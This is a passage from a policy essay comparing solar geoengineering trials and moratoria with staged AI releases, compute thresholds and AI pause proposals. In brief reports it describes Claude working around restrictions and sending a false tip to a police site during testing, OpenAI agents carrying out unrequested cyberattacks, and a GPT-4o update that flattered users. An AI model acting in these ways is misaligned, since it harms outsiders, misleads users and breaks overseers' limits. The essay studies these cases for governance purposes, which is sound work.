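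In *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that small trials can't resolve most large-scale uncertainties, such as what would happen to the monsoon. But trials can improve parts of the climate models, for instance by showing how particles form and grow, and so lead to better predictions. They would therefore judge a trial by its rigour, safety, usefulness and transparency. They also distinguish experiments, which reduce the uncertainty in a model, from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment or a deployment method works.

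By that standard, SPICE's balloon was a feasibility test. It would have released only water, so it posed little physical risk, but it would have taught scientists nothing about the climate and brought a delivery system closer to use. SCoPEx would have released particles into the stratosphere, but mainly to study them. Reviewers therefore can't judge a trial's political importance from its physical risk alone.

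SilverLining is right that a city council that owns a pier is a bad place to decide whether the world should study cloud brightening. People who oppose the whole technology could use such hearings to block every test, however good. But no government has settled the wider question, so a hearing about a small test is often the only place where anyone can raise it. Common rules like those the SCoPEx committee wants would help both sides, because people would no longer have to argue the whole question over each test.

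Until then, reviewers can judge a trial's political meaning in a limited way by asking what larger step it would make possible, who intends to take that step, and who could stop them. These are mostly questions of fact, and a reviewer can answer them without having a view on geoengineering. Drawing a firm line between research and deployment is harder. In crisis simulations described in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026), participants playing governments exploited disagreement about that line to protect their own countries' experiments. Some critics would avoid the problem by banning all outdoor tests, and others would set a size limit.

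### How developers and customers try out AI

AI developers usually release a model in stages. Their own staff use it first, then selected outside testers, then some customers, then everyone. They may also give different groups different versions, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research had to apply for the less restricted version. Governments have some influence too. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. But the developer usually sets the criteria for moving to the next stage and decides whether it has met them.

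An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 showed the weakness of this arrangement. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The new version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that it should have paid more attention to those testers. They had no formal power to stop the launch, whereas SPICE's panel could delay a balloon test because the public consultation was unfinished.

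Self-driving cars come closer to having real stage gates. In California, a company needs separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer a service to the public. In August 2023, state regulators let Cruise expand its driverless taxi service in San Francisco despite objections from city officials. In October, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Three weeks later, the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The regulators could reverse their approval, which is a great strength in a stage gate. But San Francisco had no veto, and Alameda had one only because it owned the pier.

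Some AI tests affect outsiders unintentionally. In October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing or internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, for example, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. Anthropic judged the overall impact to be minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

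Better consultation would not have prevented this, because Anthropic had no plan to involve the Philadelphia police and so had no reason to ask them. The team in Alameda, by contrast, knew that it was spraying salt near the public and could have asked first. A developer should treat any test with access to the live internet as an outdoor experiment, even if the staff running it think of it as laboratory work. Such a test needs limits that hold when the model misbehaves, and a way to detect quickly when those limits fail.

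### An approval checklist

These cases suggest six requirements for a trial that could affect people outside the team.

| Requirement | Main case | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone outside the team can refuse the trial before the design is final | SCoPEx | Reviewers first meet after the team has chosen the design |
| People whom the trial could affect hear about it in time to object | Alameda | They find out from the news |
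| Everyone involved declares patents and other financial interests | SPICE | Colleagues find out a year later |
| The team says what larger step would follow, and needs fresh approval for it | Alameda | Internal plans describe a much bigger trial than public ones |
| The team writes down in advance which findings would stop it | GPT-4o update | The launch goes ahead despite testers' doubts, and nobody can say what would have stopped it |
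| The team can detect effects on outsiders and report them within days | Anthropic's tests | Outsiders learn of them months later |

A firm testing a writing assistant on twenty volunteers could go through this list in an afternoon. A hospital or police force will find the first requirement the most awkward, because it gives someone else the power to reject the trial.

### What a small AI trial can't show

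A trial could meet all six requirements and still reveal almost nothing about dependence. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. That estimate is useful, but three months is too short for people to forget how to write a memo, and no department had yet cut its staff because of the tool.

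In a hypothetical benefits office, each of 100 staff can process one claim a day by hand. Five of them try an AI system for three months. If it fails, those five go back to working by hand, and the office still processes 100 claims a day with no backlog. The managers correctly conclude that a failure would do no harm. They then give the system to everyone and, over the next two years, let 40 people go. Now a failure leaves 60 people to process 100 claims a day by hand, with only the five-day buffer from the earlier example. The pilot's result was accurate, but only for an office with enough staff to process every claim by hand.

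This difficulty is worse for geoengineering because, as McKinnon noted, only worldwide deployment would test it completely. An AI customer has more options. An organisation with ten offices could give the system to everybody in one office, rather than a few people in each, and keep it there for two years. It could also switch the system off for a day now and then to see how well staff cope, rather than waiting for an outage. The trial would probably reveal fading skills and forgotten routines, and the other nine offices could lend staff if something went wrong.

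Even that trial would miss some of the danger, because the nine other offices would still employ people who know the work. It also couldn't show what happens when every office, including competitors' offices, relies on the same few suppliers. Developers replace their models so often that the one on trial might be off the market before the two years were up, although the results would still be some evidence of how dependent an office would become on its successors. Most organisations won't wait two years and will learn how dependent they are during full deployment, so approval of a pilot should not cover full deployment as well.

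## Moratoria and bans

Approval procedures like ARIA's apply to one trial at a time. Some opponents of solar geoengineering would rather halt the whole activity, either with a moratorium, which lasts until stated conditions are met, or with a ban, which has no such conditions. Halts that sound alike can have very different effects, depending on what triggers them, which activities they cover, whom they bind and what would end them.

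### The 2010 biodiversity decision

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty on protecting nature, adopted the best-known halt on geoengineering. The Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* reproduces the text. Paragraph 8 invites governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". Under paragraph 8(w), part of that guidance, governments should ensure that no geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and appropriate consideration of the risks. Read alone, 8(w) is a moratorium, but a government can comply with paragraph 8 by considering the guidance and then not following it.

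The parties could have chosen firmer words, as they did in a 2008 decision on ocean fertilisation (adding nutrients to the sea so that algae grow and take up carbon dioxide). That decision "requests Parties and urges other Governments" to prevent the practice, as quoted by the campaign organisation ETC Group (2024).

The 2010 decision also exempts small scientific studies in a "controlled setting" if researchers need specific data and have thoroughly assessed the possible impacts. It doesn't define "small" or "controlled". A laboratory clearly qualifies, but a balloon in the stratosphere is open to dispute. A footnote narrows the halt further, to technologies that reduce sunlight or store carbon "on a large scale". The German Environment Agency, Umweltbundesamt (2019), concludes that the smallest experiments usually fall outside the halt. SCoPEx, with only 2 kg of chalk, probably fell outside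 it too.

The United States never ratified the treaty, so the decision invites it only as one of the "other Governments", not as a party. Horton estimates that it is one of only two countries that could sustain SAI against strong opposition. The decision also gives nobody the job of judging when the scientific basis has become adequate. In 2012 the parties noted that they had no common understanding of where controls on geoengineering would best be placed. They also invited governments to report what they had done under paragraph 8(w). In a later decision, available on the UN treaty portal InforMEA, the parties noted that very few governments had replied.

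The decision is best described as a widely shared norm against large-scale use that no one can enforce. People still call it a moratorium, partly because it describes a halt and the conditions for lifting it. Nearly every country belongs to the treaty, and the parties adopted the text by consensus. They reaffirmed it in 2012 and again in 2024, when, according to ETC Group (2024), they also urged parties to ensure that it takes effect. A minister who wants to refuse a permit can cite it. Paraphrases can also make the text sound stronger. The German factsheet describes paragraph 8(w) as calling on states to ensure that no such activities happen, and leaves out the invitation to consider guidance.

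### The Non-Use Agreement

In January 2022 a group of scholars led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed something much stricter. Their Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement rests on the view that the world's present institutions can't govern the technology fairly or effectively. Governments that joined would make five commitments:

- no public funding to develop the technology
- no outdoor experiments
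- no patents
- no deployment, even if somebody else has developed the technology
- no support for it as a policy option in international institutions

The call makes no exemption for small experiments and sets no condition that would end the halt, so it is a ban. More than 500 academics have signed it. In 2023 Africa's environment ministers called for a global mechanism for non-use, and the European Parliament asked EU governments to start work on an international agreement. These political statements are not binding, but support from a continent with a great deal at stake and from a large elected body makes it hard to dismiss the idea as only an academic campaign.

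Critics object most to the fifth commitment, under which governments would oppose even assessments of solar geoengineering by the UN's climate panel. More than a hundred scientists signed an open letter in 2023 defending research, and in 2024 Edward Parson, Holly Buck and colleagues argued for more evidence and a wider debate in the journal that had published the proposal. A government that never intends to use SAI may still need to know how its rainfall would change if another country did. Supporters of non-use answer that restricting a technology doesn't silence debate about it. That is a fair defence of banning experiments, but governments could ban experiments and still let the climate panel summarise what scientists already know, so the proposal would be stronger if it didn't oppose assessments.

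### Precaution and the victims of inaction

In November 2026 an international group of scholars argued that the law already points to non-use of solar geoengineering. Their paper, whose lead author is the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, is summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026). They argue that precaution in international law ordinarily restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Like McKinnon, they think that only full-scale deployment would completely test the technology, so nobody could gather that evidence safely. They therefore want to rule out development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but let ordinary climate research continue freely. They also argue that a say in how research is run cannot replace the power to decide whether it happens. Their conclusion contradicts a May 2026 working paper in which the UN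 Environment Programme found the technology not viable at present but presented further research under global oversight as prudent.

The 2010 decision halts geoengineering until there is an adequate scientific basis for it, so if no one can obtain that basis safely, the moratorium never ends. However, the same paragraph allows some small experiments, which suggests the parties thought experiments could be useful. An adequate basis also need not be complete. Scientists learned a lot from the Pinatubo eruption, and a programme could start with a tiny dose and grow only if the results matched the predictions. But the effect of a small dose on surface temperature could take decades to detect, so the early years would test predictions about chemistry much better than predictions about rainfall.

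The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener and colleagues raised a more basic objection in 2025, that not acting also harms people. They argue that a regulator should compare the dangers of SAI with those of a hotter world without it, an approach called risk-risk analysis. Precaution alone can't decide between the two, because both are dangerous. Anthony Harding and colleagues estimated in 2024 that using SAI to cool a much warmer world by 1°C would prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, far more than it would cause through air pollution and ozone loss. Their estimate didn't include the risks of stopping SAI suddenly or of a war over the climate.

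Those omitted risks could decide the question. Over 50 years, 400,000 deaths a year come to 20 million. Suppose that the programme also created a 1% chance of a disaster that killed 2 billion people. The expected toll would be:

0.01 × 2 billion = 20 million deaths

The two sides of the comparison would then be equal. The programme looks well worth the risk at a chance of 0.1% and reckless at 5%. The disaster figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, so risk-risk analysis seldom changes anyone's mind about SAI. It is still the right comparison to attempt, and it is a reason to want assessments, since a government can't compare two risks if it has refused to study one.

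### A halt above one size

Parson and Keith had proposed a compromise in the journal *Science* in 2013. Governments would declare a moratorium on anything large enough to matter to the climate, and let researchers go ahead with tests far too small to matter. They measured size by the change in the Earth's energy balance, averaged over the globe and over a year:

- above about 0.01 watts per square metre, the moratorium would apply
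- below about 0.000001 watts per square metre, research could proceed under ordinary rules

The proposal left the range between the two limits for governments to settle later. The upper limit is less than 0.5% of the warming effect of added carbon dioxide. If 10 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year reflect very roughly 1 watt per square metre, the upper limit corresponds to 100,000 tonnes a year and the lower one to 10 tonnes. SCoPEx would have been thousands of times below the lower limit.

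The compromise gives people who fear a slide towards deployment a firm limit well short of it, and lets scientists know in advance what they may do. But SPICE's water-only balloon trial would have been allowed under any limit of this kind, so reviewers would still have to consider each trial's purpose. Many small tests could also add up, unless the limit applied to their total.

Parson and Keith chose a good unit for their limit, though. They based it on the effect on the climate rather than the number of flights or the money spent. If engineers invented a better particle, a smaller amount would reach the limit, and nobody would have to rewrite the rule.

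### State bans and chemtrails

Some American states have banned solar geoengineering with no exemption for small experiments. Jinnah and Dove date the first state bills to 2024. Tennessee passed its ban that year, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Tennessee's law forbids releasing substances into the air for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida made this a felony with up to five years in prison, and required airports to report aircraft that carry equipment for it. None of these laws provides for lifting the ban in response to scientific findings.

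Some of the support for the bans came from believers in chemtrails, the conspiracy theory that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals secretly sprayed on the population. The trails are ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes. Florida and Louisiana both told officials to collect reports of suspected spraying from the public. The bans are unlikely to reassure believers, because the trails will still be there. Other supporters objected to experiments in their sky without their consent, the same complaint that people in Alameda and Sweden made.

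The laws have had little direct effect on research, since none of the best-known experiments took place in these states. They also can't keep out particles released elsewhere. They restrict releases by purpose rather than size, so a power station may emit tonnes of sulfur dioxide while a scientist who releases a kilogram to dim the sun commits a crime. A scientist who releases the same kilogram only to study how it spreads could argue that the law doesn't apply, but few universities would want to test that argument in court. The laws therefore probably deter more research than they forbid.

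### Proposals to halt AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of models "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. The letter didn't explain how to measure power. Its minimum period was also a fixed length of time, so it could have ended without anyone having made AI safer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, now wants to slow the industry down, but *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones.

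In October 2025 the same institute called for a "prohibition" on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely, and strong public support. This is a moratorium despite its name, since it has conditions for ending. As with the 2010 biodiversity decision, nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions are met.

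The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on other advanced AI work until a new federal department had written safety rules and set up reviews. Penalties would include up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

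The bill's definitions would cause trouble even in a friendlier Congress. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A court could well decide that the best models of 2026 already match human performance that broadly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, which existing models have. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI. If that is the aim, it needs narrower wording.

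A national law also binds only one country, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to kill everyone, published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and have inspectors track the chips.

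| Proposal | What triggers the halt | Whom it would bind | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Training a model "more powerful than GPT-4" | Nobody; it appeals to all laboratories | At least six months passing |
| 2025 statement | Developing superintelligence | Nobody; it appeals for a prohibition | Scientific consensus and public support |
| 2026 bill, pause | Developing advanced AI | Developers under US law | New federal rules and reviews |
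| 2026 bill, ban | Superintelligence or "precursor" traits | Developers under US law | Only a new law |
| 2025 draft treaty | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | Countries that join | No fixed date |

The American government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies are about as free to ignore these standards as governments were to ignore the 2010 Convention on Biological Diversity decision, which only "invites" them to restrict geoengineering. The standards still have some value, because an audit is easier to demand once a company has publicly promised it, and a later law could make it compulsory.

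### What could trigger a halt on AI

For several years training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, looked like the best trigger. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and a very large run needs more chips than anyone can easily hide. California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶ operations. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, explained this by saying that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He added that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left a serious incident outside the rules. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out unrequested cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a site for sharing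 AI models, and other victims.

Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects that this would burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He put the leading models at around 10²⁷ FLOPs, a hundred times the threshold. Anthropic published its figures four days later, and they suggest that a model can be highly capable with much less compute.

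A lower line also gives inspectors more places to watch. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and a developer trains for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then:

chips needed = operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million)

| Training compute | Chips needed for 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | about 29,000 |
| 10²⁵ | about 2,900 |
| 10²⁴ | about 290 |

Few organisations can assemble 29,000 advanced chips, but many could obtain 290. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. Another user replied that the disclosure covered most of the models but not all, so the strongest may have needed more compute. Even so, a limit that covers only the largest training runs will miss more systems as algorithms improve.

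A compute threshold limits the resources used to train an AI system, whereas Parson and Keith's limit applies to an intervention's effect on the climate. As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable systems without crossing the compute threshold. A treaty that capped the number of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) flights would have the same problem, because engineers could produce more cooling per flight by finding more reflective particles.

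Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The proposal resembles a moratorium with a scientific condition for lifting it, except that each company would apply it to itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could respect the limit and still make its model more capable.

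Testing models directly would come closer to measuring their effects. However, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are getting harder to measure. A trigger also works best before anyone has built the dangerous model, but a model can't be tested until it exists.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting how a company uses its computers. In their example, the share of computing spent on making models more capable falls from 66% to 20%. They estimate that auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. The limit also requires someone to decide which work counts. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would rather count some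 harmless work than let a company avoid the limit by relabeling its research. Outsiders can't check any of this without the companies' records, though Anthropic has published its own split of computing in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with figures on how much AI research is now done by AI.

None of these measures would identify a system that is hard to withdraw. A mediocre model that processes benefit claims for a whole country could stay below every capability limit. European law partly addresses this by allowing the European Commission to consider a general-purpose model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk. The law presumes a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Wide reach doesn't necessarily mean that users depend on a model. Ten thousand firms that use one to polish emails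 could quickly stop, while a single ambulance service might not be able to. But regulators could at least use the number of users to decide where to start asking about fallback capacity. Compute could still be a simple first filter for deciding which developers must report, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of danger.

### Halting something people already pay for

Campaigners and officials stopped solar geoengineering experiments when hardly anyone was earning money from the technology or relying on it. Tennessee gave up nothing by banning it, but AI developers and their customers have far more to lose from a ban. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that a leading AI company preparing to sell shares to the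 public should help decide how fast AI development proceeds.

Because of this difference, most of the measures in the Non-Use Agreement would have little effect on AI. Withholding public money would barely slow companies funded mainly by private investment, and refusing patents would do little to firms that protect their models mainly by keeping them secret. The equivalent of a ban on outdoor experiments would come too late for products that already have hundreds of millions of users. Only the commitment against deployment would have much effect, and it would mean withdrawing products that people rely on.

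Halting the training of new models would be less disruptive, because existing ones could keep running. In Dean and Larsen's example, 51% of the computing still serves customers. But those customers would miss improvements that could matter a great deal. Amodei, whose father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, hopes AI will cure most major diseases within a decade. A long halt could therefore have victims too, so the risk-risk argument also applies to AI. It faces the same difficulty here, because nobody knows the chance of disaster.

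Investors would object to a long halt because they have paid for future models, but they seem to tolerate short ones. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In November 2026 Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next, and would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The companies chose these delays themselves, but Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. He still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

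Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, profitable chemicals sold all over the world that were destroying the ozone layer. The companies that made them could sell substitutes, customers had years to switch, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A halt on one risky kind of AI could follow the same pattern if customers had safer kinds to switch to. The pattern would not work for a halt on all AI services, because offices that have given up working by hand would have no substitute.

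David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, described the underlying dilemma in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, change has become expensive. Geoengineering's opponents acted early, when they had little evidence to act on. A halt on AI could instead apply to new dependence on a system. For instance, a regulator could forbid a supplier to take on more hospitals until those it already serves had worked for a day without the system and shown that patients came to no harm. Nobody would lose a service they already had, and an inspector could check whether the condition for lifting the halt had been met.

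## Deployment by one actor without the others' agreement

A moratorium restrains only the governments and companies that accept it. Even if most of the world chose to wait, one government could still start SAI, and everyone else would live with the effects. Scholars call this unilateral deployment and have long worried about it, because whoever goes ahead alone with a cheap and powerful technology can benefit from doing so.

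### Free riders and free drivers

Governments find it hard to cut emissions partly because each pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world. That gives each a reason to free ride on the others. Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) reverses the incentive. If cooling the planet cost a country $10 billion a year and spared it $30 billion a year in heat damage, the country would gain from paying for the entire programme, even if the cooling did $100 billion of harm elsewhere.

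Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls such a country a free driver. In his model, every country has a preferred amount of SAI, the flights cost nothing, and nobody can undo what another country does. The country that wants the most cooling adds particles until it has the amount it wants. The others then have more than they want, so they add nothing. The total is the highest amount that any single country prefers.

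Take five countries with equal populations that would like SAI to cool the planet by 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C. They all get 1.5°C. To judge how bad this is, Weitzman gives each country a loss that grows with the distance from its preferred level. He counts too much cooling three times as heavily as too little, a ratio he admits is somewhat arbitrary:

loss = ¾ × degrees of excess cooling, or ¼ × degrees of missing cooling

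| Cooling | How the world gets there | Total loss of the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| 0°C | Nobody uses SAI | 0.75 |
| 0.2°C | The five choose the level with the smallest total loss | 0.70 |
| 0.5°C | The middle country gets its way | 0.93 |
| 1.5°C | The free driver gets its way | 3.38 |

The free driver's choice is more than four times as bad as having no SAI, and it would still be worse than none if the two kinds of error counted equally. But this depends on the countries' preferences. If the other four countries wanted 1.2°C or more, the free driver's choice would benefit them, and Weitzman notes that a free driver can be better than nothing.

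Weitzman also proves that a vote can produce the best level of SAI. With his three-to-one ratio, any increase should need three quarters of the votes, and any decrease only one quarter. In the example, four of the five countries would vote to go from 0 to 0.2°C, which is enough, but only three would vote to go from there to 0.5°C. Weitzman calls his proposal naive, since states rarely let a vote bind them.

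In 2008 the political scientist David Victor imagined an even smaller free driver, "Greenfinger", a very rich person who appoints himself protector of the planet. An article on E-International Relations suggests that $10 billion and two or three years of effort might be enough to alter the climate significantly. *Musk's wild new plan to save the world* (Ecarma, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, the billionaire who controls the rocket company SpaceX, wrote at the end of August 2026 that "space satellites to control temperature and massive geo-engineering will be needed", though this was a social media post and not a programme.

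### Who could really act alone

The political scientist Joshua Horton argued in 2011 that unilateral deployment is largely a myth, and later work on aircraft has strengthened his case against "Greenfinger", the hypothetical wealthy individual who deploys alone. Smith and Wagner (2018), in *Stratospheric aerosol injection tactics and costs in the first 15 years*, compared ways of lifting sulfates to the lower stratosphere and chose a new type of aircraft, because no existing one can carry heavy loads that high. Their programme would grow from about 4,000 flights in its first year to about 60,000 in its fifteenth. Physics World's *Could an anti-global-warming atmospheric spraying programme really work?* reports their conclusion that such a programme would be unlikely to remain secret.

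Only a few companies could build the aircraft and engines. Horton and his co-authors argue that these companies depend so heavily on orders from their home governments that they would be very unlikely to start without at least tacit consent. A billionaire who could afford SAI might therefore find no company willing to supply the planes. The operator would also need low-latitude airfields in both hemispheres, because cooling only one hemisphere would shift the tropical rain belt towards the other. Of the ten states that could build a fleet, Germany, Japan and Canada have no such airfields today.

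A programme over the poles could fly lower but would also be expensive. Wake Smith told an audience in 2024 that it would require doubling the airports at places such as Stockholm and Anchorage and building new ones in Chile and Argentina, for about $15 billion. According to Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024), he concluded that only the largest economies could pay, which fits the Salata Institute's doubts about rogue players.

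Countries that could deploy alone would still have reasons not to. According to Horton's *Unilateral Deployment* (SRM360, 2024), the benefits of cooling would take years to appear, would be uncertain in size, and would be shared by the whole world, while sanctions, isolation or even military strikes would come quickly and fall on the country that had acted. A leader who weighed these things would look for partners first.

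This argument is convincing for billionaires and small states, but less so for the United States and China. Horton and his co-authors studied a programme that reaches 1°C of cooling by 2050, which they regard as extreme and not sensible. A smaller or slower programme would need fewer planes and might provoke less resistance. The planes may also become easier to obtain. SRM360 reports on a design by the company Iris Aero that could make a suitable plane easier to develop than people had assumed.

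Leaders may also want SAI for reasons unrelated to the climate. *Solar Geoengineering as a Status Symbol in International Politics* (Horton, 2026) suggests that a conspicuous programme that few others could match might appeal to a government as a sign of its power, much as a space programme does. Horton thinks this would make larger deployments more likely. The prestige motive also weakens his earlier argument, because a government gains some prestige from the first flight and gains less if it shares the programme with partners.

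### The unilateralist's curse

Free drivers cause trouble because countries want different things, but acting alone can go wrong even when every country wants what is best for the world. Suppose twenty countries could each start SAI, and each honestly tries to judge whether it would be beneficial. Nineteen decide it would not, but the twentieth makes a more optimistic estimate and goes ahead.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. When any one actor can go ahead, the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the most optimistic of many estimates is usually too high. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia in 1859, but it took only one landowner,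 Thomas Austin, who thought that a few could do little harm.

Suppose that an action is in fact bad, and that each of ten actors has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it good. Then:

chance that at least one acts = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If six of the ten had to agree, the chance would be about 0.015%. The actors' judgment would be no better, but it would take six mistakes rather than one to cause the action.

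These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently and that the action is bad. The table shows how the figures change when either assumption changes.

| Situation | Goes ahead if one actor is enough | Goes ahead if six of ten must agree | Goes ahead if all ten must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad idea; each wrongly approves it 10% of the time, independently | 65% | 0.015% | almost never |
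| The same, but half the time all ten share one judgement | 38% | 5% | 5% |
| The same, but all ten always share one judgement | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Good idea; each wrongly rejects it 10% of the time, independently | almost always | 99.8% | 35% |
| Good idea; each wrongly rejects it 60% of the time, independently | 99% | 17% | 0.01% |

When actors share the same judgements, acting alone is less dangerous, but voting is also much less useful. If ten governments rely on the same climate model and the model is wrong, their agreement adds almost nothing to the opinion of one. In a LessWrong discussion of the unilateralist's curse, a commenter proposed that people form their own views without pressure to conform, then combine those views before anyone does something important. This is sensible because a vote protects against mistakes only if the voters have made up their minds separately.

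The last two rows cover excessive caution. When each actor seldom makes a mistake, a majority vote still works well, but requiring unanimity blocks a good idea about two times in three. Bostrom and colleagues regard this as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor now decides. When most actors are wrong, even a majority vote fails, and progress depends on an actor who ignores the vote.

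*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, the post that began the LessWrong discussion, argues that this last case is the common one. In its view, people already conform too much, societies punish dissenters with everything from lost promotions to prison, and a new principle of conformity would make this worse. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands when most of them saw no need. Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better. They reply that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the others, and that the pressure to conform may have weakened in science.

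Neither side has counted the cases. It is better to choose between the two errors by asking which one people could correct later. A committee that wrongly refuses a trial can approve it next year, after losing a year's benefits, but nobody could collect the rabbits once they had been released. Acting alone is therefore most worrying when the action is hard to reverse and affects people who had no say.

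Bostrom and colleagues offer several remedies. The actors can share their evidence, or hold a vote and respect it. Letting one person chosen arbitrarily decide, such as the tallest, would also remove the bias, since a single judge makes the mistake 10% of the time rather than 65%. An actor who can't consult anyone can set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of their model, two actors should each require an estimate about half a typical error above zero before going ahead, and four actors a full typical error. Someone who finds that several well-informed people could have done the same thing but didn't should ask what those people know.

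Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such safeguards exist. Armstrong lists rare but extreme risks, weak regulation and new technologies as such situations, and says future AI combines all three.

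### Make Sunsets and Stardust

In the best-known unilateral release so far, Luke Iseman, founder of the start-up Make Sunsets, launched balloons from the Mexican state of Baja California in April 2022, each carrying only a few grams of sulfur dioxide. Miller's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat* describes him as unapologetic about the criticism that followed. The company sells "cooling credits" and claims that one gram of the gas offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year.

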